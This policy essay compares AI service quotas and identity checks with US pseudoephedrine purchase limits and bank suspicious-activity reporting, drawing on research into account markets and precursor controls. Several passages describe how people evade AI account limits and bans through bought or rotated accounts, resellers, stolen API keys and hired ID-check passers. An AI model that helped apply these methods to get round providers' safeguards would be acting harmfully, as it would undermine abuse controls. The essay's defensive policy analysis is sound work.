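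Sellers also kept large stocks of accounts. The typical account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and for one seller the typical age was 323 days. A waiting period like the one OpenAI used to have would do little to stop a buyer who can get accounts older than the waiting period. Anthropic's limits should be harder to get around this way because they rise with use, and an idle account builds no usage history.

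The researchers used their purchases to train a detector that recognised how the sellers registered accounts. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts, including many that hadn't yet sent any spam. Of 14,067 accounts that the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were useless when delivered. Of 6,879 bought two weeks later, 54% were useless.

The sellers' listed prices barely changed. But at 4 cents per account, a buyer who got no replacements for dead accounts would have paid about 40 cents for each working one just after the suspensions and 9 cents two weeks later. So a very successful mass ban raised the real price about tenfold, but most of that increase was gone by then.

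Judging by appeals, only about 6 in 100,000 of the suspensions were mistakes, but that figure leaves out innocent people who didn't appeal.

Google had a similar experience with phone checks. For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (2014), Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and studied another 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. The study's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, report prices of $85–500 per thousand accounts, or about 9 to 50 cents each.

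Account prices fell by 30–40% while sellers were exploiting free internet phone numbers, then returned to their earlier level after Google restricted those numbers. Sellers were still in business a few months later, but they had mostly moved to other phone services. A company can therefore treat a fall in the price of its accounts as a warning that a check has stopped working. It can also buy accounts and study them, as the Twitter researchers did.

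Google still limits how many accounts each phone number can create. On its help page, *Verify your account*, Google tells people who reach the limit that they can use a friend's or relative's number. This is sensible advice for an honest person who shares a phone, but it also lets someone get around the limit by using the numbers of willing friends.

Established accounts can cost far more than new ones. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one marketplace, with an average asking price of about $14,400, but the 1,590 sales with a disclosed price averaged only about $730. Buyers were mainly paying for an audience, which an AI account doesn't have. But an AI account with very high limits, or with access to a model restricted to vetted users, might also sell for much more than a new one.

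### Free AI access spread over many accounts

Many AI services give each user a free allowance. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that exploit free access by turning what was meant for a company's own website or app into an API that other programs can use. 93% of these projects began in 2026.

The researchers traced 1,588 routes from these APIs to 64 AI services. On 304 of the routes (19.1%), the software could choose between accounts or rotate through them. Some projects switch to another account when one runs out of free use. At least one project needs no account, because it uses ChatGPT's free access for people who haven't logged in. A per-account quota doesn't apply there, so the company has to limit something else, such as requests from one network address.

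These figures count software projects, not users. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", while ten projects had 89% of the stars. Many projects also shared code. The 19.1% is the share of projects that support several accounts, but someone who uses one of them may have only one account. Hou and colleagues also left out projects that rely only on paid access. Paid access probably matters more for large-scale misuse because free allowances tend to be small.

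Hou and colleagues cite a figure from the payments company Stripe, which suspected multiple-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies. This may be a better guide to how many people open extra accounts. Most of those people may only have wanted another free trial.

Of the 62 AI services whose terms Hou and colleagues could find, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved, but only 35 restrict extra accounts or repeated claims of free allowances. They recommend that companies check, at the point where the model runs, whether a user is entitled to free access, limit the reuse of login credentials and watch for coordinated use across accounts.

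### Renting access from a reseller

Someone who doesn't want to open accounts can pay a reseller to pass their requests to the AI company. In *Free tokens for sale*, Okta, which sells login security, reports discounts of 70–90% on subscription prices. One service charged 5–15% of the official per-token price and had 881 users.

At those rates, an answer that costs an ordinary customer 3 cents costs the reseller's customer less than half a cent. The reseller's customer doesn't need an account with the AI company, and if the company bans one of the reseller's accounts, the reseller can switch to another. For the attacker in the cost model, *c* falls to almost nothing and each answer is cheaper.

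The reseller still has to get accounts. The service with 881 users said it relied on the free credit that cloud companies give to new customers. Because it sells access at 5–15% of the official price, $100 of credit brings in $5–15. If each new cloud account cost the reseller more than that, the business would lose money. (One cloud company offers another $100 to customers who complete certain tasks, which would double the break-even price.) A fairly modest check or smaller credits could therefore put this kind of reseller out of business. The check would do much less to stop someone who values the answers at their full price.

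Many of the customers are probably harmless. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the market partly to researchers and students who can't afford the official prices or who live where the companies don't offer access. Tightening regional restrictions may therefore create more customers for resellers.

Discounted accounts carry risks for the buyer. A reseller can read every question, which should worry anyone planning a serious crime, and can secretly substitute a cheaper model. Some sellers deliver nothing. Okta describes a seller with a history of cheating customers who charged $40 for an account with an AI video service. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, notes a rise in fake offers of Claude access since January 2026. A working account may therefore cost much more on average than the advertised price.

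### Stolen keys and logins

In another investigation, Okta examined data that malware had collected from 5,871 computers. Criminals released it for free in August 2026 to advertise their paid collections. The data included 24 working API keys for four AI services, or about one for every 245 computers. It also contained 164 unexpired login tokens for Anthropic, which could let a thief into an account without a password. Some of these tokens may not have worked, because companies can log users out when they detect a theft.

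The keys and tokens are free to anyone willing to search for them, but their owners can lose a lot. Okta mentions bills of $25,000 for one software architect and nearly $1 million for an organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers cap the use of their own keys. If the architect had set a $500 monthly cap, the thief could have spent at most $500 that month. This is one of the few cases where a low quota clearly benefits the customer.

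Keys can also leak without malware. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, tested 17,022 add-ons for AI agents. They found that the add-ons leaked credentials for many kinds of service, and that 89.6% of the leaked credentials were immediately usable. Deleting a credential from the original add-on doesn't remove it from copies other people have made, so the owner also has to cancel it.

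Identity checks don't stop account thieves, so stricter checks could make stolen accounts more valuable. A company that introduces stricter checks therefore has more reason to protect logins, for example with keys that expire quickly.

### How much an ID check adds

None of these studies measured the price of an AI account that had passed a document and selfie check, or how often forged documents and synthetic faces pass such a check. They therefore don't show whether the check adds $5 or $500 to the price of an account.

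The COTSI prices give a rough idea of how much an ID check adds to the price of an account. A verification costs less than $5 even in Japan and Australia, which have photo ID rules. But a vendor can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, which spreads the cost of getting past the rules over many sales. A check by an AI company should raise the price of its accounts by more, because passing it yields only one account.

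An attacker can also pay a real person to pass the check. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents hire people for small jobs. Eight offers involved credential or account fraud, at a median of $13 per worker. Four were for "identity proxy" work (presumably doing something in one's own name for somebody else), at a median of $60 an hour.

Twelve offers are very few, and they don't show that anyone accepted. But if people would pass an ID check for $13–60, the 11 accounts in the 200-answer example would cost about $140–660. That price would take most or all of the $15 a reseller earns per account, but it would be a small expense for a company that wants to copy a leading model.

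### The first account and the next one

A check can make the first account expensive without making it harder to return after a ban. The table compares getting a first account with returning after a ban, for an attacker willing to use their own identity. The prices are rough estimates from the evidence above.

| Check at sign-up | First account | Another account after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | About 10 cents to $1.24 | The same again |
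| ID document, with no comparison to earlier ones | A few minutes with their own document | A few minutes with the same document |
| ID document, compared with those of banned users | A few minutes with their own document | Another person's identity, perhaps $13–60, or a successful forgery |

The two ID checks are equally easy for a new customer, but only the second makes a ban hard to escape, because the company keeps a record of whom it has banned. To enforce bans, a company probably gains more by comparing new customers' documents with that record than by making everyone's first check stricter.

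Okta recommends that AI companies require a passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device, when someone signs up. It has seen bots make over 105,000 attempts to register with one AI video company, and hasn't yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. However, Okta sells passkey support. Fraudsters also have little reason to deal with passkeys while so many services don't require them. Passkeys may still help stop bots, but Okta concedes that they won't stop a determined person from creating an account, and that person could presumably create another after a ban.

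## Purchase limits on pseudoephedrine and what happened to methamphetamine

The cold medicine pseudoephedrine has one more oxygen atom per molecule than methamphetamine, an addictive and mostly illegal stimulant. People with little knowledge of chemistry can remove that atom in a makeshift laboratory. US states began limiting purchases of the medicine in 2004, and the federal government followed in 2006.

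According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report from the audit agency of the US Congress, most US methamphetamine laboratories make less than two ounces at a time, often for the cook's own use, while "super labs" in Mexico and California can make over ten pounds in a day. Each gram of methamphetamine requires more than a gram of pseudoephedrine. The US eventually limited purchases to 9 grams per person every 30 days, so making two ounces (56 grams) of methamphetamine would take at least seven people's allowances, and making ten pounds would take more than 500 people's.

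The small laboratories did a lot of damage for the amount of methamphetamine they produced. They caught fire, left toxic waste in homes and motel rooms, and affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011. Closing them therefore did some good even if users could still buy the drug elsewhere.

Congress tried several narrower rules before it limited how much cold medicine each person could buy. As Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg recount in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013), a 1988 law regulated bulk powder but not tablets, and later laws covered larger retail sales but exempted blister packs. Each time, methamphetamine producers switched to whatever was still unregulated, until many US laboratories depended on ordinary packets of cold medicine. In 2004, police reported over 24,000 laboratory incidents, a count that includes dumped chemicals and equipment.

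Oklahoma restricted retail sales that year, and more than 30 states had similar laws by November 2005. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, signed in March 2006, then set a national minimum. *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), the Drug Enforcement Administration's rule implementing the Act, introduced two limits: a shop may sell one customer at most 3.6 grams a day, and a customer may buy at most 9 grams in 30 days. The shop must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the customer's identity and record the sale in a logbook.

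The limit is higher than one person with a cold should need. An adult taking the usual maximum of 240 milligrams a day would use 7.2 grams in 30 days. A parent buying for a whole family could reach the limit.

### From paper logbooks to NPLEx

The logbook held the customer's name, address and signature, the product, the quantity, and the time of sale. A clerk could use it to enforce the daily limit in one shop, but it didn't show what the customer had bought elsewhere. Someone who visited ten pharmacies could buy 36 grams in a day, four times the monthly limit. This was a crime by the buyer, as DEA's *CMEA General Information* explains, but police had to go from shop to shop and compare handwritten pages to discover it.

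Electronic tracking linked the shops' logbooks. In the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which 17 states were using by December 2012, the shop enters the customer's identity details before the sale. The system adds up sales to that identity at every linked shop, including those in other states, and displays an alert to refuse the sale if it would exceed the limit. The clerk can override the alert in special cases, such as a threat of violence. Manufacturers of the medicine pay for the system, presumably in part because the main alternative is a prescription requirement, which would reduce their sales.

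In 2011, shops in the 11 states then using NPLEx made about 15.5 million sales and blocked about 435,000, or 2.7% of attempts. The blocked sales would have supplied over 1.1 tonnes of pseudoephedrine. Some of the blocked buyers were probably patients or parents who had lost count of their purchases, but nobody knows how many. A few blocks had other causes, since the system can also refuse buyers who are too young or have been convicted of making methamphetamine.

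Police in Indiana and Tennessee found that blocking purchases made it harder to identify people trying to exceed the limit. Their earlier systems let people exceed it and then reported them, which gave police a suspect and often grounds for a search warrant. NPLEx stopped the purchase, so the buyer never broke the limit. It can still alert police whenever a particular person buys. A Tennessee task force used such an alert to discover that a buyer had sold the medicine to a methamphetamine cook in Mississippi.

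### Closing two suppliers in 1995

The largest disruption of the US methamphetamine market came in mid-1995, a decade before the Act, when the government shut down two large suppliers whose chemicals were reaching methamphetamine producers. It did not involve limits on individual shoppers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) treated this sudden change as a natural experiment and followed the market before and after it.

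The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Hospital admissions for heroin and cocaine didn't change, so a general fall in drug use probably doesn't explain these changes. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

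The price then returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen. The researchers, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, thought the government had succeeded at first because a few companies dominated the supply of the chemicals, and they doubted it could repeat that success with drugs that have many sources.

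A federal law that tightened control of the same chemicals also took effect in 1995. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, lists studies that attribute a 48% fall in Californian hospital admissions to that law. It also lists the 50% fall that Dobkin and Nicosia attribute to the closures. These are probably two measurements of the same fall, so it's hard to tell how much the law and the closures each contributed.

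### What the state sales limits did

The state laws of 2004 to 2006 make a better test of rationing, because 35 states adopted them at different times. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that have just adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that haven't. Their basic equation is

*Y*_st = *β* *L*_st + *α*_s + *γ*_t + *ε*_st

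where *Y*_st is, for example, the number of laboratories that police found in state *s* in month *t*, and *L*_st is 0 before the state's law and 1 after it. The term *α*_s accounts for lasting differences between states, *γ*_t for anything that affected the whole country that month, and *ε*_st for chance. The effect of the law is *β*. In further versions, the researchers also let each state follow its own trend.

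The laws reduced the number of laboratories found by about five per state per month, or 36%, from an average of 13.9. DEA had earlier reported a larger fall, telling Congress in 2005 that laboratory seizures fell 51% over a year of data from Oklahoma. But the national decline had begun before most states passed their laws, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates their effect.

Police find only some laboratories, and a logbook may help them find a larger share. If a law halved the number of laboratories and raised the chance of finding each one by 10%, the number found would fall by only 45%. Dobkin and colleagues therefore think the 36% estimate is, if anything, slightly too low.

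Methamphetamine itself remained as easy to get. Its price averaged $49 a gram, and the estimated effect of the laws ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, depending on the version of the model. The share of workers who tested positive for amphetamines didn't change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about a tenth. Hospital tests and drug arrests showed no clear effect either, though those estimates were less precise.

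The small laboratories' limited share of supply explains much of this. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the laws cut production capacity within a state by about 26%, or 17% if they exclude the statistically uncertain effects on larger laboratories. DEA had estimated that domestic laboratories with a capacity below ten pounds supplied 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004. A 26% cut in that share would remove about 9% of the total supply, which importers could apparently replace without raising prices.

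### Smurfing

Methamphetamine laboratories became more common again from 2007. Federal, state and local officials gave GAO two main reasons. One was a new production method that worked in very small batches, so an addict could use less medicine at a time and might not need anyone else's allowance. The other was "smurfing", in which several people each buy no more than the legal amount and then pool it. Smurfing closely resembles structuring in banking, in which people split a large payment into small ones.

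Tracking didn't prevent the return. The table shows laboratory incidents in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest.

| State | Tracking began | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Whole US | – | Over 24,000 | About 7,000 | Over 15,000 | 13,530 |

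Tracking didn't keep the number of laboratories down, even though the software worked as its designers intended. But these figures don't show that tracking was useless. Incidents might have risen even faster without it, and it may have helped police find more of the laboratories that existed. A typical incident in 2011 also involved less methamphetamine than one in 2004.

Smurfing pays well enough to attract recruits, and in the cost model each recruit costs little. GAO reports that a box bought for $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. The average box sold through NPLEx in 2011 held just under 2 grams, so one person could buy four a month within the limit and make a profit of roughly $90 to $370. Recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly.

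Some groups also used false identities. In 2012, a traffic stop in Tennessee led police to at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The tracking system had blocked one of their purchases. They bought about 9.5 grams per ID, roughly one month's allowance. Eight people could have bought 648 grams in that time under their own names without exceeding the limit, so the false IDs got them hardly any extra medicine. The IDs presumably helped them hide the pattern of purchases, since no name kept appearing month after month.

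False IDs also made the records less useful in court. An advisory board of drug investigators told GAO that prosecutors had come to prefer eyewitnesses and surveillance to database entries, which made each case slower and more expensive.

### Prescription-only laws and the dispute over Oregon

Oregon in July 2006 and Mississippi in July 2010 went further and required a prescription. Smurfing then became much harder because every recruit needed a doctor's cooperation. Police in both states told GAO they knew of no laboratory supplied through forged or improper prescriptions.

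Mississippi's laboratory incidents fell by 66% from their peak to about 321 in 2011. In Oregon, incidents had already fallen by almost 63% between 2004 and 2005, before the prescription law, and then fell further. Using a statistical model that adjusted for policing, population and other factors, GAO found that Oregon's law was associated with a fall of over 90% in the rate of incidents. But two 2012 studies, by James Cunningham and colleagues and by Strauberg and Sharma, found no such effect. GAO suggests that the results differ because the teams used different models and methods and downloaded the data on different dates.

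Oregon's experience probably can't show whether requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine reduces the number of methamphetamine laboratories. Cunningham's team found that a 2005 rule, which still allowed sales without a prescription, had already cut laboratory seizures by 47%, so there were few left for the later prescription law to prevent. Incidents also fell in every neighbouring state between 2005 and 2011, by 76% in California and 94% in Washington, although none of those states required a prescription.

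Mississippi is better evidence, because its law took effect when the state still had many laboratories. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (a different Cunningham) compared the state with a synthetic counterfactual, a blend of other states used to estimate what would have happened in Mississippi without the law. They found 77% fewer laboratory seizures, according to Giommoni and colleagues, but no effect on the price of methamphetamine. The raw figures for 2011 need some caution, because the DEA had no money to clean up laboratories from February to October and police had less reason to report them. In southeastern Missouri, where most communities adopted local prescription rules, incidents fell by nearly half from 2010 to 2011, while the total for Missouri rose by almost 7%.

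Buyers could still cross a state line to get pseudoephedrine. Shops in states bordering Mississippi recorded over 172,000 purchases by people with Mississippi IDs after those states joined NPLEx. Many of these people may only have had colds, but Mississippi police believed a substantial share of the medicine went to methamphetamine laboratories. Arkansas and Alabama later passed laws that closed much of this gap.

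### Project STOP in Australia

Australia's tracking system began in Queensland in November 2005. According to the Pharmacy Guild of Australia's *Project STOP*, it was meant to address "pseudo runners" going from pharmacy to pharmacy while the authorities in the eight states and territories hardly communicated with one another.

*Assessing the utility of Project STOP in reducing pseudoephedrine diversion* (Ferris, Devaney and colleagues, 2016) explains how Project STOP works. The pharmacist enters the customer's photo ID number. If that person has bought pseudoephedrine recently, the pharmacist sees their purchases from the last 100 days and can allow the sale, refuse it or record a "safety sale". In a safety sale, a pharmacist who is suspicious but wants to avoid a confrontation hands over the medicine and quietly flags the customer. On average, pharmacists refused 2.4% of requests and recorded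 another 2.1% as safety sales.

The researchers estimated that an adult might reasonably need ten boxes a year, and treated anyone with 21 or more transactions as a suspected runner. In a typical year, three-quarters of customers made a single purchase, and about one in 750 made 21 or more. The number of suspected runners fell from 648 in 2010 to 461 in 2013. The highest number of pharmacies that any suspected runner visited in a year fell from 132 in 2007 to 19 in 2013, so buying from many pharmacies had evidently become harder.

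The effect on laboratories is much less clear. Laboratory detections in Queensland had been falling by about 1.1% a month since January 2004, well before Project STOP. In July 2008, just after 90% of pharmacies had joined, they began to rise by 8.6% a month and nearly tripled in about a year before levelling off. Ferris and colleagues had no comparison group, so they couldn't separate the system's effect from changes in policing or production. They suggest that refused sales later fell because fewer people were trying to buy for laboratories. This is plausible, but refusals would also fall if runners had learned to stay under the threshold or send their friends.

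*Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine* (Mazerolle et al., 2017) used 192 months of police data and found no significant change in production offences. Arrests for supplying methamphetamine rose for at least a year, which suggests that sales records may have helped police catch people even if they didn't reduce production.

### Production moves to Mexico

Buyers within the US got around the limit by smurfing, but imports did more to keep methamphetamine available. Freylejer and Orr (2023), whose work Giommoni and colleagues summarise, estimate that the sales restrictions raised the cost of domestic production by 114–190%. Without imports, the price of methamphetamine could have more than doubled. The imported share of the market rose from about 60% to 75–85% near the Mexican border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest from it. The switch to Mexican methamphetamine prevented 62–83%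 of the price rise that the restrictions would otherwise have caused.

Mexico then tightened its own controls on pseudoephedrine, starting in 2005, and banned it in 2008. Producers could use an older process that starts from other chemicals, but it yields a mixture that is typically about half as potent as the form of methamphetamine made from pseudoephedrine. That more potent form became much rarer in US seizures after 2005.

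The change of chemicals didn't limit the market for long. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while average purity rose from 56% to 92%. Domestic production eventually fell too, by 56% between 2010 and 2015. Cheap imports may have contributed as much to that decline as the purchase limits did, because someone who can buy strong methamphetamine cheaply has little reason to make it at home.

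Controls higher up the supply chain have a better record, if a temporary one. Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures against drug chemicals, mostly those used for methamphetamine. They judged 7 of the 25 retail measures effective, compared with 5 of the 10 wholesale measures and both closures of large suppliers. The second closure, of a Mexican pharmaceutical company in 2007, was followed by a 45% fall in the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past month, though use had partly recovered by 2013. (The counts are only a rough guide, since a retail measure could qualify as effective by reducing the number of laboratories alone.)

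Restrictions can also change who produces the drug. The Czech Republic limited sales of medicines containing pseudoephedrine in 2009, when small producers dominated the country's methamphetamine market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no fall in arrests or poisonings, but more involvement by organised crime. Producers can more easily replace the few packets a friend might buy for them if a criminal group can bring in medicine from a neighbouring country.

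### What patients lost

For most patients, the limit means a short wait at the counter. If showing an ID and recording the sale takes two minutes, these steps took about 516,000 hours for the 15.5 million NPLEx purchases in 2011, spread over many people. Some patients also found the medicine harder to get. The Conversation's *Why you have to show ID to buy cold and flu tablets* notes that some Australian pharmacies stopped stocking it.

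A prescription requirement costs patients more, especially those without insurance who have to pay to see a doctor. In Mississippi, pharmacies and shops supplied about 749,000 units of pseudoephedrine in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a fall of about three-quarters. Some of the fall came from units that had gone to laboratories and some from sales that moved across the border, but much of it was probably people with colds who went without or took something else. GAO heard of few complaints in either state, though nobody had surveyed patients about the change.

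Many people instead took phenylephrine, a decongestant that stores could sell from open shelves. In 2023, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that phenylephrine taken by mouth doesn't relieve a blocked nose at the usual dose, and in November 2024 the agency proposed removing it from non-prescription products. Because the effective medicine was behind the counter, patients had spent years buying one that didn't work. Most couldn't have known this, since colds get better anyway, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the restrictions did them no harm.

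### What carries over to AI services

The case for shared records also applies to AI, because a customer who reaches a quota or is banned at one company can go to another, just as a runner could go to another pharmacy. But published AI quotas are so high that adding up a person's use across companies would rarely catch anyone. A shared list of banned customers would probably help more, and NPLEx has a rough equivalent in its blocks on people convicted of making methamphetamine. AI companies would first need identity checks good enough to tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

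Shared records still don't catch a group whose members each stay within the rules. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts, with about six requests each per day, were like smurfs who each buy a legal amount of pseudoephedrine. An AI company can look for links between accounts, which NPLEx wasn't designed to do. It can also choose between the two kinds of tracking that American police compared, hard blocks and quiet flags. A block stops the next request but shows the user where the limit is, while a flag lets the company watch the account and find others connected to it. Flagging is safer for a distillation campaign than for a weapons question, because one more answer to a distiller matters much less.

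Limits on pseudoephedrine and limits on AI use are both less effective when people can turn to a substitute, such as methamphetamine from Mexican laboratories or an open-weight model. The closures of 1995 and 2007 suggest that controls work best when a few suppliers dominate, as they do among the most capable hosted models, and that the benefit may last only months or a few years. Displacement is also a bigger problem for AI controls, because a fraud operation that moves to another model does its victims no less harm. When methamphetamine production moved out of American homes, by contrast, fires and child poisonings there became less common, even though people used as much of the drug as before.

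Requests to an AI model are a poor equivalent of grams of pseudoephedrine. A laboratory uses up a predictable weight of pseudoephedrine in each batch, so a limit in grams directly limits how much one person can make. Patients also need only a certain amount, so Congress could set the limit well above ordinary use and still far below what a large laboratory needs. By contrast, an honest programmer may send an AI model more requests in an hour than a would-be poisoner sends in a year, and a dangerous answer can be copied and used any number of times. Distillation comes closest to the pseudoephedrine case because training a model this way takes answers in bulk, but the finished model can also be copied, so a quota can only delay the first one.

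## Bank reporting of suspicious transactions and what it catches

A bank looking for money laundering, in which criminals move money to hide where it came from, has to decide whether an ordinary-looking payment is part of a crime. This is closer to an AI company's task of judging an ordinary-looking question than a pharmacist's task of enforcing the pseudoephedrine limit, which only requires adding up grams. US banks have had to report to the government under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, so there is a good deal of evidence on what their reports achieve.

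### From a new account to a police search

When a restaurant owner opens a business account, the bank checks the owner's identity and finds out who else owns the company. After that, it has to report some transactions under a fixed rule and others when it suspects a crime.

Under the fixed rule, a bank must file a currency transaction report, or cash report, when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in one business day, even if they take place at different branches or in different accounts, according to the US tax agency, the IRS (2026). If the owner deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon, the bank has to report the deposits. The bank isn't accusing the owner of anything by filing the report.

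The bank's software also monitors the account and raises an alert when activity looks unusual. Bad press about a customer can trigger an alert too, as Baer (2017) told Congress on behalf of the banking industry. An employee then investigates and either dismisses the alert or files a suspicious activity report (SAR). According to GAO, banks must generally file a SAR for any suspicious transaction they identify of $5,000 or more.

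Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 464 agencies that can search its database directly. Teams of investigators in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to pick out promising reports and assign them to an agency.

Investigators can also send questions to banks. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, they used FinCEN to ask nearly 14,000 financial institutions about 6,883 suspects, and received 64,259 matches.

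### Splitting deposits to avoid a report

Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000. Because this threshold is public, someone with $30,000 in drug money can avoid a cash report by depositing $7,500 on each of four days, which is called structuring. If structuring were not a separate offence, neither the bank nor the customer would have broken the reporting rules.

Congress closed this gap in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. A prosecutor has to prove that the customer split the money for that purpose, but not that it came from crime. A shopkeeper who splits honest takings to avoid the paperwork can therefore be guilty too.

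A reporting threshold slows launderers down even when everyone knows what it is. Depositing $1 million at one bank without triggering a cash report takes one person at least 100 business days. But ten people with accounts at ten banks each could deposit the same amount in a day, a weakness that per-account quotas share.

The threshold also makes some launderers easier to spot, because few people have any other reason to make a long series of $9,500 deposits. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, found that at the banks that kept track, 18% of alerts concerned structuring.

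Careful launderers can avoid such obvious patterns. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that the weaknesses of fixed rules led the government to introduce the suspicious activity report (SAR) in 1996. The government deliberately left the meaning of "suspicious" vague, so that launderers couldn't avoid being reported by following a simple rule and banks had to keep learning how laundering works.

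### From alerts to police inquiries

The Bank Policy Institute surveyed 19 of its members about their work in 2017. The last row below is a rough estimate that applies the median follow-up rate, from the banks that recorded one, to all 19.

| Stage | Number in 2017 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million | – |
| SARs filed | Over 640,000 | 4% |
| SARs that led to a police inquiry | Roughly 26,000 | 4% |

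On these figures, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The banks also filed more than 5.2 million cash reports, and an average of 0.44% of those led to an inquiry. The banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work, or roughly $94,000 for each SAR that police followed up. The actual cost per SAR is lower because the money also paid for cash reports and other compliance work.

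These banks would save money under looser rules, and the survey probably understates how useful the reports are because it counts only cases in which investigators contacted the bank. Investigators can also read a SAR in FinCEN's database without contacting anyone.

The number of reports has kept growing. Baer put the number of SARs at almost two million a year in 2017. In fiscal year 2025, banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million cash reports, up from 4.3 million and 20.6 million three years earlier.

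### What investigators get from the reports

Police agencies defend the system by counting how many of their cases involve the reports. The IRS's criminal investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025, and almost 89% of their investigations had at least one report about the main suspect.

This doesn't show that the reports made a difference. An agency can count a search that finds nothing useful, and a tax cheat who owns a busy restaurant will have cash reports on file for the same reason an honest owner does.

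The share of the IRS's investigations that began with a report, 11.7%, is more informative. FinCEN's breakdown implies that about 10% of all these investigations began with a SAR and only about 1% with a cash report, although businesses file more than four times as many cash reports. Reports based on human judgement therefore seem to produce far more leads on average than those triggered by a fixed threshold. Cash reports may be more useful later in a case, as evidence of where the money went.

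FinCEN also lists how many of the year's SARs named people under investigation in each of five FBI programmes. The counts total about 20,000, or 0.4% of the year's 4.8 million SARs. Some SARs may be counted twice, but other agencies also use them, and one that seems useless now may help an investigator in five years.

Bank reports were linked to 47.6% of active FBI investigations into organised drug crime but only 15.1% of those into international terrorism. Terrorism needs much less money. According to Takáts, the September 11 attackers transferred about $500,000, while one launderer moved up to $550 million for two drug cartels. Activity that needs a large volume is easier to find, as is also the case with AI misuse.

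Some investigators value the reports highly. Lormel (2018), a former FBI official, told the Senate that they were essential to defending the US against terrorists and criminals. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 database users, 90% of respondents said the data helped them identify new leads. But FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful, and frequent users may have been more likely to answer.

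There is no figure for how many crimes police would have failed to solve without the reports. The Bank Policy Institute notes that the law requires reports with a "high degree of usefulness", yet very little is known about which reports meet that standard. Baer said in 2017 that examiners measured whether banks wrote policies and filed SARs, but not whether they provided valuable intelligence. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, review several kinds of evidence and conclude that the system is expensive and "seems far from effective", though they agree that its effects are hard to measure.

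FinCEN's clearest results come from its Rapid Response Program, which starts when a victim reports a theft. In fiscal year 2025, the programme received reports of $362.6 million in stolen funds. Its partners froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million. This works because the victim knows about the theft and a bank can still stop the money.

### How much criminal money the system stops

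*FinCEN files underscore urgency of AML reform*, a finance-industry opinion piece in American Banker, says the anti-money-laundering system catches "as little as 1%" of laundered money. The UN's drugs and crime office estimates that criminals launder 2–5% of the world's GDP each year, or $800 billion to $2 trillion, so 1% would be $8–20 billion.

The amount of money laundered is too uncertain to calculate precisely what share governments seize. Takáts traces the common estimate of 2–5% of world GDP back to 1998, when the head of the International Monetary Fund called it a consensus. The upper end is two and a half times the lower, so the estimated share seized would vary by the same factor even if governments knew exactly how much they had seized.

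A low share also doesn't prove that the rules achieve little. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge their clients 5–15% of the money. Some of that fee presumably pays for getting around the rules, so the rules make crime less profitable even when nobody gets caught. A perfect deterrent would lead to no seizures, although there is little sign that bank reporting deters crime nearly that well.

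### How fines can bury the useful reports

A government can fine a bank for failing to report a launderer, but not for reporting an innocent customer. In 2004, newspapers covered a false suspicious-transaction report on Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how large fines can produce more reports but less information.

In the model, a share *α* of transactions are money laundering. A bank that examines a transaction gets a signal that is right with probability *δ*. If the signal is innocent, the chance that the transaction is laundering anyway is

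*β*₀ = *α*(1 − *δ*) / (*α* + *δ* − 2*αδ*)

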